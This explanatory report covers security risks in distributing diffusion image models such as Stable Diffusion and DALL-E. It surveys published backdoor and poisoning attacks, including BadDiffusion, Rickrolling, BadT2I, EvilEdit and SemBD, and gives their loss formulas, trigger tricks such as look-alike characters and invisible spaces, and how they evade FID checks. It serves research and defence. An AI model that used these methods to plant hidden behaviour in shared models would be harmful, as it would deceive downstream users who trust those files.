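# Security risks in distributing commercial diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E

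## What are Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, and how do such models reach users?

Stable Diffusion and DALL-E are text-to-image generators, programs that create new pictures from written descriptions. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 are diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. OpenAI revealed the first DALL-E in 2021 and let the general public try a beta version in mid-2022, according to Itdaily's *OpenAI retires AI image model DALL-E*. The London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion the same summer, together with academic researchers and the software firm Runway.

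OpenAI kept DALL-E's weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) on its own servers and sold access to the results. Stability AI instead let anyone download Stable Diffusion's weights as a file, known as a checkpoint, and run or modify the model on their own computers. Models released this way are called "open-weight", though their developers may still keep the training data and training code private.

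Training a diffusion model takes a lot of time and computing power, so most people and companies use one that somebody else trained. This exposes them to two threats, either of which can be present without the other. An attacker may have trained or edited a hidden behaviour into the weights, so that the model sometimes produces images the attacker chose. The package may also contain ordinary malware, which runs on the computer that loads it.

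### From a prompt to a picture

When someone types "a red bicycle in the snow" into Stable Diffusion, the text encoder, a network that turns a prompt into numbers, splits the phrase into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a list of numbers for each. A token's list depends partly on its neighbours, so "bicycle" gets different numbers in "red bicycle" and "blue bicycle". These numbers steer the denoiser, the network that forms the image by gradually removing noise, through layers called cross-attention, where each region of the unfinished image draws more heavily on some words than on others.

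The program also fills a grid, much smaller than the final picture, with random noise. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as compressing images into a smaller set of numbers and doing all the denoising in that compressed form. In version 1.5, a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 numbers and its compressed form holds 16,384.

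At each step, the denoiser receives the noisy grid, the step number and the numbers from the prompt, and predicts the noise in the grid. The program subtracts some of the predicted noise and repeats the process, often a few dozen times. After the last step, another network, the decoder, expands the cleaned grid into pixels.

The denoiser learns to do this by training on images with added noise. The developer adds a little noise to an image at each step of a fixed schedule, where βₜ sets the amount at step t. *UFID*, by Guan, Hu and colleagues, restates the standard formula that gives the noisy image at any step directly, so the developer doesn't have to add the noise one step at a time.

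xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the original image, ε is freshly drawn random noise, and xₜ is the noisy image at step t. ᾱₜ is the product (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₜ), which shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as t increases. When ᾱₜ is 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise, and a person could still make out the bicycle. When ᾱₜ is 0.01, the mixture is only 0.1 times the image plus almost full-strength noise.

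The developer knows exactly what noise went in, so marking the denoiser's answer is easy. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction:

loss = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

Here, ε̂ is the denoiser's prediction, and c stands for the numbers the text encoder made from the caption. A model that takes no text has no c. Training repeats this step over a huge number of captioned images and adjusts the weights a little each time.

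Generation uses the same prediction in the other direction. Writing αₜ for 1 − βₜ and z for the compressed grid, Chen and colleagues give one step as:

zₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [zₜ − ((1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε̂(zₜ, t, c)] + σₜ · ε

Each step subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise from the current grid, rescales the result, and adds a small amount of fresh noise whose size is σₜ.

The training loss does not measure whether a picture is truthful, lawful, or something the user would have wanted, which matters for security. Those properties depend on which images and captions the developer trained on, and on whether anyone has changed the weights since.

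### Add-on files

Changing a model's weights used to mean retraining the whole model, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 0.86 billion weights in its denoiser alone. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, requires much less computation. It produces a small add-on file that changes a base model's behaviour, for example to add a drawing style or a character. *LoRA*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public collection of models, notes that researchers first developed the method for language models and that it has since become very popular for image models.

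The trick is to leave the original weights alone and learn a compact correction. A layer of the network is a table of numbers, W, with m rows and n columns. LoRA adds the product of two thin tables:

new weights = W + α · B · A

B has m rows and r columns, while A has r rows and n columns, and r is small. Fully retraining a layer with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns means adjusting 1,000,000 numbers. With r set to 8, B and A each hold 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 numbers, so the LoRA stores 16,000, or 1.6% of the full count. Multiplying B and A still gives a 1,000 by 1,000 table, so the LoRA can change every number in the layer.

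The factor α sets how strongly the add-on affects the model and is unrelated to the αₜ and ᾱₜ in the noise formulas. At 0 the add-on has no effect. Users typically set α to a value up to 1, and Chen and colleagues note that each LoRA on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, comes with a recommended value. LoRA files are often between 2 and 200 megabytes, small enough to share easily.

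Training a LoRA also takes modest computing resources. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) describes a June 2026 benchmark in which using a LoRA to teach a 4-billion-parameter image model to draw a particular toy cat took just under 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a gaming computer can provide. A LoRA may alter the denoiser, the text encoder or both. A user can also add the correction permanently to W and save the result as an ordinary checkpoint, leaving no separate add-on file to examine.

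### What is available in late 2026

OpenAI no longer serves DALL-E to developers. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's record of retired models, shows that the company gave notice on November 14, 2025 and removed DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 from its API (application programming interface, a connection through which one program sends requests to another) on May 12, 2026. A DALL-E option inside ChatGPT lasted a little longer. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* gave its retirement date as August 30, 2026.

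DALL-E's replacement is a family of models called GPT Image, which OpenAI releases and retires quickly. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the release of GPT-Image-2.5 to September 8, 2026, and of GPT-Image-2.6, in versions named Sunburst and Flare, to November 4. By mid-November, OpenAI was recommending the two 2.6 versions in place of every older GPT Image model on its retirement list. That list already includes GPT-Image-2, which OpenAI had suggested as the substitute for DALL-E only months before and will shut down on February 10, 2027.

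OpenAI's retirement list gives names and dates but no architectures, so it remains unclear whether GPT Image, OpenAI's current product, is a diffusion model. The research on backdoored diffusion models applies directly to Stable Diffusion and its relatives, but we would need evidence about how GPT Image works to extend the findings to it.

An open-weight model has no comparable shutdown date, because its developer can stop supporting it but can't delete the copies on other people's disks. Chen and colleagues counted 261 new LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, in a single month of mid-2025 on LibLib, a Chinese sharing site. The model is also still a standard subject for experiments, so a recent paper may be testing a model that is several years old. Liu and Zhang (2026), for example, ran their main experiments in *TOKENSCANNER* on the 1.5 family.

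Newer open-weight models are harder to rank because no official list exists. FLUX, from Black Forest Labs, is a common choice for demonstrations, and Hugging Face used a small FLUX.2 model for its toy-cat benchmark. People also make add-ons for Z-Image-Turbo and Qwen-Image, which is from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to one user in the forum thread *Is support diffusers.Pipeline's LoRA file?*. Liu and Zhang also tried their method on Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, which use transformers as denoisers instead of the older U-Net design.

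Krea 2 is another 2026 release. According to Noqta, its denoiser is a 12-billion-parameter transformer, and the model comes in two versions, a raw one for further training and a fast one that needs only 8 denoising steps. Companies with less than $1 million in annual revenue may use it commercially for free. The part that compresses and decompresses images comes from Qwen Image, so anyone who downloads Krea 2 is relying on work by two developers.

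### The route from developer to user

Diffusers is Hugging Face's software library for running these models. A typical example in its documentation uses a few lines of code to fetch FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs' account and then load a LoRA add-on for Ghibli-style characters from a different account. The resulting picture depends on files from two publishers, and a reader who copies the example probably checks neither.

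Commercial routes can be longer. For example, a developer uploads a base model to a model hub, a site where people publish and download models. A hobbyist fine-tunes it (trains it further) on fantasy art and publishes the new checkpoint. Someone else makes a LoRA for that checkpoint or blends three existing LoRAs into one. A cloud company lists the result in its catalogue, an app maker rents it from there, and a customer types a prompt into the app. Each party can examine different things.

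| Who | What they add | What they can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The base model | Training data, training code and weights |
| Model hub | Storage, listings and search | The uploaded files, descriptions and sample images |
| Fine-tuner | Further training | The base weights and their own data, but rarely the base model's data |
| Add-on maker | A LoRA, or a blend of several | The base weights and their own training images; for other people's LoRAs, only the files |
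| Cloud catalogue | Computers to run the model | The weights of open models, plus whatever the supplier discloses |
| App maker | A product around the model | The weights after a download; only requests and results through an API |
| End user | A prompt | The picture |

The first row overstates what developers can check. Chen and colleagues point out that developers train the large base models on web-scale collections such as LAION-5B, which has billions of image-and-caption pairs, too many for any staff to look through. Developers do have the list of pairs, though, while everyone further down the chain has to judge the model by its weights or the pictures it produces.

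Having a model's weights gives users only limited help in detecting hidden malicious behaviour. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of numbers and see that a certain word will produce a certain logo. A specialist can run statistical tests on the weights, which a customer of a closed service can't do, but that takes skill and a reason to be suspicious. Chen and colleagues found that users of LoRA sites mostly choose by attractive preview images, titles and community ratings. The two sites they studied, Civitai and LibLib, had automated scanners and human reviewers for those preview images and could look for copies of popular models, but had no tools to search the weights for malicious behaviour. The study deliberately left out Hugging Face, so its finding may not apply to every hub.

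A closed service shortens the route to users, but it can still involve more than two parties. Microsoft, for example, also offered DALL-E 3 through its Azure cloud. In February 2026 an Azure customer, Nico (2026), asked in *Confirmation on DALL·E 3 retirement timeline and extension policy (Azure OpenAI)* for the exact retirement date and whether GPT Image was the official replacement, because a product already depended on the model. Customers of a hosted model depend on the host to tell them which model is running and how long it will be available.

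### Two meanings of "model-as-a-service"

Security papers often place these attacks in a "model-as-a-service" (MaaS) setting, a term with a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, a company runs the model and customers send it requests through an API. DALL-E worked this way. The wide sense covers any supply of a ready-made model to others, including downloads. Guan and colleagues use the wide sense, in which users either query a diffusion model through an API or download it from the internet.

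The difference matters when reading results, because researchers who report a danger "in the MaaS scenario" may have tested a checkpoint downloaded to their own machine, not a commercial service. Hugging Face fits both meanings because it lets people download models and also advertises API access to more than 45,000 of them through outside computing companies. From here on, MaaS has the wide sense unless otherwise noted.

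### How big the hubs are

Hugging Face (2026), in its spring review of open-source AI, reported that in 2025 it had grown to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models. Nvidia gave higher figures in September 2026, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* reports: more than 18 million users and over 3 million models. Those totals cover models of every kind, including language models. For image generators alone, KDnuggets puts the number at about 90,000. (The same article suggests that the hub hosts the models behind DALL-E. OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 and 3 only as a service, so a download with that name deserves suspicion.)

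Hugging Face still belongs to its existing shareholders because Nvidia's agreed $12.93 billion purchase was not due to close until the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

The spring review found that about half of all models on the hub had fewer than 200 downloads each, while the top 200 models, or 0.01%, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. An attacker who uploads an unknown model will therefore probably reach almost nobody, and would do better to target a popular model or upload what looks like an improved version of one. Independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, and many of them adapt and redistribute other people's models. As a result, much of what people run has been adapted or redistributed by someone other than the original developer.

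Add-ons dominate among image models. Liu and Zhang write that Hugging Face examined 10,000 image-generation checkpoints in June 2026 and found that more than 70% were LoRAs, a type of lightweight add-on. The figure comes from *Beyond LoRA*, where the exact count is 7,111. The sample came from an external site that the article doesn't name, not from Hugging Face's own hub. Among only the lightweight add-ons in that sample, 95% were LoRAs. On its hub, the company looked at 20,834 model descriptions that mention exactly one lightweight training method, and 98.4% of them mention LoRA, but that count also includes language models. None of these numbers is the share of all image models, and *Beyond LoRA* calls them imperfect estimates, but LoRA predominates in all three.

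Specialist sites also handle a large volume of models. Chen and colleagues report that Civitai trained 868,069 LoRAs per month, citing a case study by Runpod, a company that rents out graphics processors. They add that the most popular LoRAs often get hundreds of thousands of downloads, and sometimes millions. The monthly training figure comes from a supplier's promotional material, so it is better treated as a rough indication of scale.

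### Backdoors and how researchers score them

A café owner downloads a free add-on that gives pictures a watercolour look, and she makes posters with it all winter without any problems. In spring she types "iced lavender latte" into a prompt, and the cup on the poster carries a rival chain's logo. The logo is still there when she tries again with a different background.

The add-on has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone trained or edited into the model and that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. That condition, the trigger, is the phrase "iced lavender latte". Triggers can also be rare words, single characters that look like ordinary letters, or, in models that take no text, a pattern in the starting noise. Guan and colleagues point out that an attacker can aim for a class of images, such as cats, or a concept, such as erotic content, rather than one fixed picture,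 and this makes the behaviour harder to recognise from the outside.

LoRA sites also use the word "trigger" for something harmless. Civitai lists "trigger words" beside each add-on, which call up the advertised style or character. This report calls those "activation words" and uses "trigger" only for the attacker's hidden condition.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered generations that show what the attacker wanted. If a tester who knows about the lavender latte generates 200 posters with that phrase and the logo appears on 190 of them, the ASR is 95%. Measuring it requires knowing the trigger, which is why ASR appears in papers by people who planted the backdoor themselves. ASR also doesn't measure how often the logo appears without the trigger. Chen and colleagues report that separately as an "error trigger rate", because users will soon notice an add-on that produces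 the attacker's content on ordinary prompts.

The other common number is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which measures how far generated images differ statistically from a set of reference images. A standard image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of numbers. The researcher then compares the average (μ) and the spread (Σ) of those lists in the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

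The first part grows when the averages move apart, and the second grows when the spreads differ. Tr means the sum along a table's diagonal. A lower score means the two sets are closer, and sets with identical averages and spreads score 0. Attack papers use FID to show that a backdoored model still makes good pictures from normal prompts. A low score wouldn't tell the café owner that her add-on is safe, because it can score as well as a clean one unless the test prompts include lavender lattes.

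## How is a backdoor put into a diffusion model?

An attacker can put a backdoor into a diffusion model by training the model themselves, retraining one component, editing the finished weights, or planting examples in data that somebody else will train on. Researchers developed most of the basic methods between 2022 and 2024, largely on models that are now old. Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly focused on making these methods require fewer resources or harder to detect. All of them change the pictures a model makes, and none runs malicious code on the user's computer.

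### Control of the whole training run

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) describes one of the earliest attacks, BadDiffusion. The paper assumes a user who downloads a model, measures the FID of its pictures, and keeps it if the score matches the publisher's claim. The attacker therefore needs a model whose ordinary pictures score as well as a clean model's, but which produces one chosen picture whenever the trigger is present. The models in these experiments took no text, so the trigger had to be added to the starting noise.

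A clean model learns from images that fade into pure noise. BadDiffusion adds a second set of examples, which fade into noise with the trigger showing through. Call the attacker's chosen picture y, and let r be an ordinary training picture with the trigger, say a grey box, pasted onto it. At each step the attacker adds noise as usual and also pulls the image a little towards r:

x′ₜ = √αₜ · x′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − √αₜ) · r + √βₜ · ε

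Subtracting r from both sides gives:

x′ₜ − r = √αₜ · (x′ₜ₋₁ − r) + √βₜ · ε

This is the clean noising step again, except that it acts on the gap between the image and r. The shortcut for jumping straight to step t still works, starting from y − r. Adding r back gives the backdoored formula, which sits here under the clean one:

clean: xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

backdoored: x′ₜ = √ᾱₜ · y + (1 − √ᾱₜ) · r + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

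When ᾱₜ is 0.64, the backdoored mixture is 0.8 times the attacker's picture y, plus 0.2 times the triggered picture r, plus 0.6 times the noise. When ᾱₜ is 0.01, the weight on y falls to 0.1, the weight on r rises to 0.9, and the noise is almost at full strength. By the last step, y has practically gone, and the mixture is r with noise on top.

The software that generates pictures stays the same, and at each step it still subtracts a portion of whatever the denoiser predicts. On the backdoored route, subtracting the noise alone would leave r behind. So the attacker changes the answer that the denoiser has to learn for poisoned examples, from ε to:

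ε + kₜ · r, where kₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ) / (1 + √αₜ)

The paper prints kₜ in a longer form that simplifies to this. Since αₜ is close to 1 at every step, kₜ is roughly half of √(1 − ᾱₜ). Near the start of generation, when the grid is almost all noise, the right answer is the noise plus about half of r. Each subtraction removes some of both the noise and the triggered picture, so y gradually appears.

The denoiser trains on clean and poisoned examples together, so the same weights learn two behaviors. It learns to turn plain noise into an ordinary picture and noise containing the trigger, a grey box, into the target image y. It can learn both because only the poisoned inputs contain the outline of the trigger.

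Chou and colleagues tested this on a small model that Google had already trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures 32 pixels wide. They fine-tuned it on mixtures of clean and poisoned examples; the poisoning rate is the share that were poisoned. They measured success by the target error, the average squared difference between the pixels of the generated picture and those of y, so 0 means a perfect copy. The table shows the results for a grey-box trigger and two of their five targets, a picture of a hat and a plainer pattern labelled "Corner".

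| Poisoning rate | FID, hat model | Target error, hat | FID, corner model | Target error, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (untouched model) | 14.83 | 0.241 | 14.83 | 0.106 |
| 5% | 8.53 | 0.158 | 9.92 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 8.81 | 0.0070 | 10.98 | 0.0026 |
| 20% | 8.89 | 0.00001 | 12.86 | 0.00015 |
| 50% | 10.25 | 0.00001 | 20.10 | 0.00002 |
| 90% | 19.09 | 0.00001 | 55.42 | 0.000004 |

Chou and colleagues conclude that a poisoning rate of 5% is enough in most settings, but their fine-tuning results suggest a rate closer to 10%. At 5%, the hat error had fallen only from 0.241 to 0.158. A similarity score, where 1 means identical, was 0.31 at 5% and 0.97 at 10%. Training a model from scratch at 5% gave a near-perfect hat, with an error of 0.000003, but the model's ordinary pictures had a worse FID of 18.01.

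Up to a point, the ordinary pictures score better after the attack than before. This may simply reflect the extra training on CIFAR-10. A comparison with a clean model given the same extra training would settle the matter, but the paper's report of it is contradictory. It gives that model's FID as about 28.59 and calls this better than the untouched model's 14.83, although a lower FID is better.

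Fine-tuning a model to add the backdoor took only 50 passes over the data, compared with 400 for training from scratch. With half the examples poisoned, 10 passes were enough to bring the hat error down to 0.0007. The attack also worked on larger pictures, using a public model of celebrity faces at 256 by 256 pixels, with a pair of glasses as the trigger and a cat as the target. Poisoning half the examples there cut the error from 0.385 to 0.00002, while the FID improved from 8.43 to 7.51.

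Someone typing prompts into an app doesn't choose the starting noise, which limits who could set off such a backdoor. The attack is more practical when the user supplies an image. Chou and colleagues tested it on inpainting, the repair of damaged pictures. The model repaired ordinary pictures but returned the attacker's target when the picture contained the trigger.

BadDiffusion also depended on the sampler, the procedure that turns the denoiser's predictions into steps. Many faster samplers leave out the fresh noise that the original sampler adds at each step. In one test with a stop-sign trigger and 10% poisoning, the target error was 0.0095 with the original sampler and 0.128 with a faster sampler called DDIM, only slightly below the untouched model's 0.148.

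In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) traced the failure to the correction for r, which must be twice as large as the one BadDiffusion teaches if the sampler adds no fresh noise. Once they matched the correction to the type of sampler, poisoning about 10% of the training data was enough for the backdoor to work with the seven samplers they tried on CIFAR-10.

*VillanDiffusion* also moved the trigger into the prompt. The authors fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and left its text encoder alone. With text available, the shifted noise is no longer necessary, because the words can tell the denoiser which route to take:

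loss = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖² + ‖ε − ε̂(yₜ, t, c′)‖²

The first term is the ordinary training loss for an image and its caption. In the second, yₜ is a noisy copy of the attacker's picture, and c′ is the numbers the encoder produces from the same caption followed by the trigger. Both terms train the model to predict the plain noise ε, so the attack uses normal training on an unusual set of examples.

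How well the backdoor worked depended heavily on the trigger. Chou and colleagues tried ten triggers on two sets of captioned pictures, one of faces and one of Pokémon, and measured how much each trigger changed the encoder's numbers for a caption. The odd string "mignneko" changed them a lot and worked well on both sets. The word "anonymous" worked on the faces but hardly changed the numbers for the Pokémon captions, so the denoiser could not distinguish captions with the trigger from those without it, and the attacker's picture appeared about as often either way.

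### Retraining only the text encoder

An attacker can avoid that problem by changing the encoder itself. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (*Rickrolling the Artist*, 2022) did this to CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and left the denoiser unchanged. They mainly used look-alike characters as triggers. The Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "о" look the same on screen, but a computer stores them as different characters and the encoder treats them differently.

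The method begins with two copies of the encoder. One, the teacher, stays as it is. The other, the student, trains on captions with two demands. For an ordinary caption, it must produce the same numbers as the teacher. For a caption with the Cyrillic letter in it, it must produce the numbers the teacher gives for a different prompt, which the attacker has written:

loss = d(E(w), Ẽ(w)) + β · d(E(p), Ẽ(v′))

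E is the teacher and Ẽ the student, w is an ordinary caption, v′ is a caption containing the trigger, and p is the attacker's prompt. d is a measure of distance, and β sets the weight of the second requirement. After this training, the student encodes a request for boats on a lake with one Cyrillic "о" in it as a request for the singer Rick Astley, so the denoiser draws him instead.

An attacker can put a backdoor into the text encoder using only a collection of English text, without any images or access to the encoder's original training data. Adding one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single data-centre graphics card. In most of the examples, swapping a single character in the prompt replaced the whole picture, though for some prompts traces of the original request remained until more than one character was swapped.

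Struppek and colleagues measured how closely the triggered pictures matched the attacker's prompt instead of reporting an attack success rate, because they thought a single rate described pictures badly. The match held up even with 32 separate backdoors in one encoder.

In a second version of the attack, the trigger adds an attribute to the picture and leaves the rest of the scene the same. For example, it can turn the scene black and white, or make the word "male" always add some extra characteristic. This version is less reliable with subjects that have a very distinctive look, such as celebrities. The same method has also been used to remove unwanted content, by mapping words about nudity to an empty phrase so that the model would stop drawing it. Prompts about taking a shower could still produce nudity, since they imply it without using any of the erased words.

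Few people would type a Cyrillic letter into an English prompt by accident, so Struppek and colleagues suggest that the attacker could offer a tool advertised as improving prompts, or spread ready-made prompts online for others to copy. Emojis, acronyms and ordinary words also work as triggers, and users may type these on their own.

A tampered encoder can also compromise tools that don't generate images. Researchers put an encoder with 32 backdoors into a search tool for LAION-5B and sent it the same query 32 times, with a different trigger character each time. For each trigger, the tool returned images close to the attacker's corresponding prompt.

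Encoder attacks can also disturb prompts that contain no trigger, a problem called semantic drift. With many prompt-replacing backdoors in the encoder, its accuracy on a standard image-recognition test fell slightly below the clean encoder's 69.82%. *Rickrolling the Artist* also reports in its text that the student's agreement with the teacher on ordinary image captions began to fall, although the caption for those results names a different measure. The attribute version showed almost no such change. The FID of ordinary pictures improved as the number of backdoors grew, so a buyer who relied on FID would have missed any drift.

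### Fine-tuning and direct edits

A backdoor can take more forms in an image generator than in an image classifier, where an attacker can do little except force a wrong label. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark for these attacks, lists swapping objects, changing styles and inserting patches among an attacker's possible goals. Earlier work on the BadT2I attack had compared all three.

In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) backdoored Stable Diffusion 1.4 by fine-tuning its denoiser. Their trigger was a zero-width space, which is invisible on screen but still reaches the text encoder. Their simplest backdoor makes the model put a fixed patch in the upper left corner of the picture. The attacker pastes the patch onto training images, adds the trigger to their captions and trains the denoiser on these pairs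 with the usual loss. A second loss term keeps the denoiser's predictions for clean captions close to those of a frozen copy of the original.

The object backdoor, which turns dogs into cats or motorbikes into bicycles, uses the frozen original as a teacher in another way. The attacker takes a photograph of a cat, changes "cat" to "dog" in the caption and adds the trigger. The student is given this false caption and trained to match the prediction that the teacher makes from the true one. This links the trigger to the idea of swapping the animals, and the effect carried over to words that were not in the training captions. For example, a triggered prompt for a puppy gave a kitten. The style backdoor works the same way, with phrases such as "oil painting" added to the caption that the teacher is given.

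Backdoors that added a patch were much easier to train than those that changed a picture's subject or style. The best patch appeared in 98.8% of triggered pictures, while the dog-to-cat swap worked in 65.8% and the watercolour style in 60.1%. The clean model's FID was 12.97, and the backdoored models scored between 12.75 and 13.44, a difference no user would notice.

Zhai and colleagues also tried the ordinary phrase "I love diffusion" as a trigger. At first, the patch appeared even in pictures whose prompts contained only some of those words. After they included partial phrases among the clean examples, the patch appeared only when the prompt began with the whole phrase.

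BadT2I needed hundreds of captioned images for an object swap. Personalisation tools need far fewer because they are designed to teach a model one new thing, such as the owner's dog, from a handful of photographs. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses these tools to insert a backdoor by pairing the photographs with the wrong words. After training on four to six pictures of a particular chow chow labelled "beautiful car", the model generates that dog when asked for a beautiful car.

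One study compared two tools that fail in very different ways. Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the text encoder's dictionary. If the attacker registers "beautiful car" as a single entry, the phrase gets its own embedding, while "beautiful" and "car" keep theirs. The attack success rate was 99% or 100% for every object tested.

DreamBooth adds no words to the dictionary and retrains the denoiser, so existing words have to stand for both a car and a dog. Its attack success rate ranged from 44% to 100%, and it badly damaged the model's output for prompts without the trigger. When asked for a backpack without the trigger, the clean model produced a recognisable one 98% of the time, while models backdoored through DreamBooth averaged 9%. For fridges, the figure fell from 94% to 6%. Textual Inversion left both figures almost unchanged. Victims would probably stop using a model backdoored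 through DreamBooth long before anyone typed the trigger.

The small number of photographs is close to the minimum the attack needs. With the trigger "[V] car" (where "[V]" is a made-up marker) and six training pictures, the attack success rate (ASR) was 1% when two of the pictures showed the dog and the other four showed cars. It rose to 75% with three pictures of the dog and 100% with six.

Huang and colleagues report 99.3% for their own attack and 69.4% for BadT2I. The second figure is exactly the average of the two object-swap rates in the BadT2I paper, 65.8% and 73.0%, so they seem to have taken it from that paper without rerunning the attack on their own task. Replacing every dog with some cat is a different task from replacing a phrase with one particular dog, so the gap is weak evidence about which method is better.

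Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, skipped training altogether. Their edit targets the denoiser's cross-attention layers, in each of which a table of weights W multiplies the numbers from the prompt. Let p be the numbers for the trigger and q the numbers for whatever the attacker wants to appear. The attacker looks for a new table W′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖W′ · p − W · q‖² + ‖W′ − W‖²

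The first part pushes the new table to give the trigger the same result that the old table gave the target. The second pushes it to change as little as possible. *REDEditing* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of attack, points out that a formula gives the new table directly, without gradual training. Under that formula, other prompts mostly still work because the edit shifts the result for another word only in proportion to how much its numbers overlap with the trigger's. Wang and colleagues report an edit that takes less than a second, alters 2.2% of the parameters and succeeds up to 100% of the time on Stable Diffusion.

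| Attack | What the attacker must be able to change | Data | Time | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, patch (Zhai and colleagues) | Denoiser weights, through training | General web images with captions | Under 2 hours on four data-centre graphics cards | 88.5–98.8% |
| BadT2I, object swap | Denoiser weights, through training | 500 captioned images | Four times as many training steps as the patch | 65.8–73.0% |
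| BadT2I, style | Denoiser weights, through training | General web images with captions | Four times as many training steps as the patch | 60.1–75.7% |
| Textual Inversion (Huang and colleagues) | The text encoder's dictionary | 4–6 photographs | Minutes | 99–100% |
| DreamBooth (Huang and colleagues) | Denoiser weights, through training | 4–6 photographs | Minutes | 44–100% |
| EvilEdit (Wang and colleagues) | Cross-attention weights, by direct edit | The trigger and target phrases | Under 1 second | Up to 100% |

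The ASR column doesn't rank the attacks, because each team chose its own targets and test of success. Zhai and colleagues trained special classifiers to decide whether a picture showed the backdoor, while Huang and colleagues asked CLIP which of two objects the picture resembled more. The columns for data and time are easier to compare, and they show how quickly the attacks became easier. In 2022 the attacker rewrote the training procedure, and by 2024 editing a file for one second was enough. Backdoored LoRAs also take little data and time to make.

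### Control of the training data only

An outsider with no access to the model has a harder job. They can't use BadDiffusion, because it requires changing how the training program adds noise and which outputs it treats as correct. Text triggers are more feasible, because an outsider can plant them in ordinary training data using captioned images. Zhai and colleagues tested this with their patch backdoor by removing the extra training term that protects clean prompts and mixing poisoned image-caption pairs into the data. The patch still appeared, but it was less accurate, and ordinary pictures were worse at every poisoning rate they tried.

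*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no trigger. An automated process adds a logo to existing training images where it could plausibly appear, such as on a mug or a bag. The captions don't mention the logo. A model trained on enough of these images learns the logo as a normal part of pictures and adds it to new ones even when the user doesn't request it. If the captions had named the brand, the model could have associated the logo with the name and left it out of other images.

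The attack was tested on a large collection of high-quality images and on small sets meant to teach a style. A logo detector found the brand in a high proportion of the generated images, and the inserted logos looked natural to human evaluators. The behaviour has no hidden trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the strict sense, and a search for triggers would find nothing. However, anyone who generated a few dozen images and looked at them closely would have a fair chance of noticing the repeated logo.

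Nightshade often comes up in the same discussions, but Shan, Ding and colleagues at the University of Chicago built it so that artists could defend their work against companies that collect images without permission. It alters a picture of, say, a dog so slightly that people still see a dog, but a model trained on it learns the features of a cat. After training on enough of these pictures, the model draws something wrong whenever anyone asks for a dog. *Nightshade* (2024) reported that fewer than 100 altered images could spoil one concept in SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, and that the damage spread to related words.

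Nightshade shows that an outsider can use very few images to change what a large model generates for a common word. Unlike a backdoor, which must stay hidden until it is triggered, Nightshade works by making the model visibly worse.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some researchers are still concerned about the time and memory that backdoor attacks need, in spite of EvilEdit. *STEDiff*, a 2026 conference paper, observes that most attacks fine-tune a model, which takes a lot of both. It argues that much of this effort is redundant, because attackers retrain more parts of the model and cover more denoising steps than they need to. *BadBlocks* (2025) follows a similar idea and alters only selected blocks of the U-Net. Someone inspecting a backdoored model may therefore find most of the denoiser exactly as its original developer left it.

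Backdoor triggers have changed more than the resources an attack requires. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, criticize earlier attacks for relying on unnatural prompts that people can't easily read. An odd string or an invisible character works well in an experiment, but a real user may never type it, and a defender can search for it.

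*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SemBD, an attack triggered by a meaning instead of a fixed phrase. The trigger is a combination of subject, action, object and scene, and it works however the user words it. In the earlier example, the café owner had to type "iced lavender latte" to get the rival's logo. With SemBD, the logo might appear whenever she asked for a barista handing a customer a cold drink in a sunny courtyard, even if she wrote that a customer in a sunny courtyard was taking a cold drink from a barista.

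SemBD can use a sentence's meaning as the trigger because the text encoder gives sentences with the same meaning similar numbers. In a test on a clean model, 11 paraphrases of one scene were close together in the encoder's output, and closer still after the cross-attention layers. SemBD edits the same kind of weights as EvilEdit, but through a short training process. It trains the layers to respond to each of several paraphrases as the original model would respond to the attacker's prompt. The difference between two prompts after an edited layer is at most a fixed multiple of their difference in the encoder's output, so paraphrases the attacker never wrote should also activate the backdoor.

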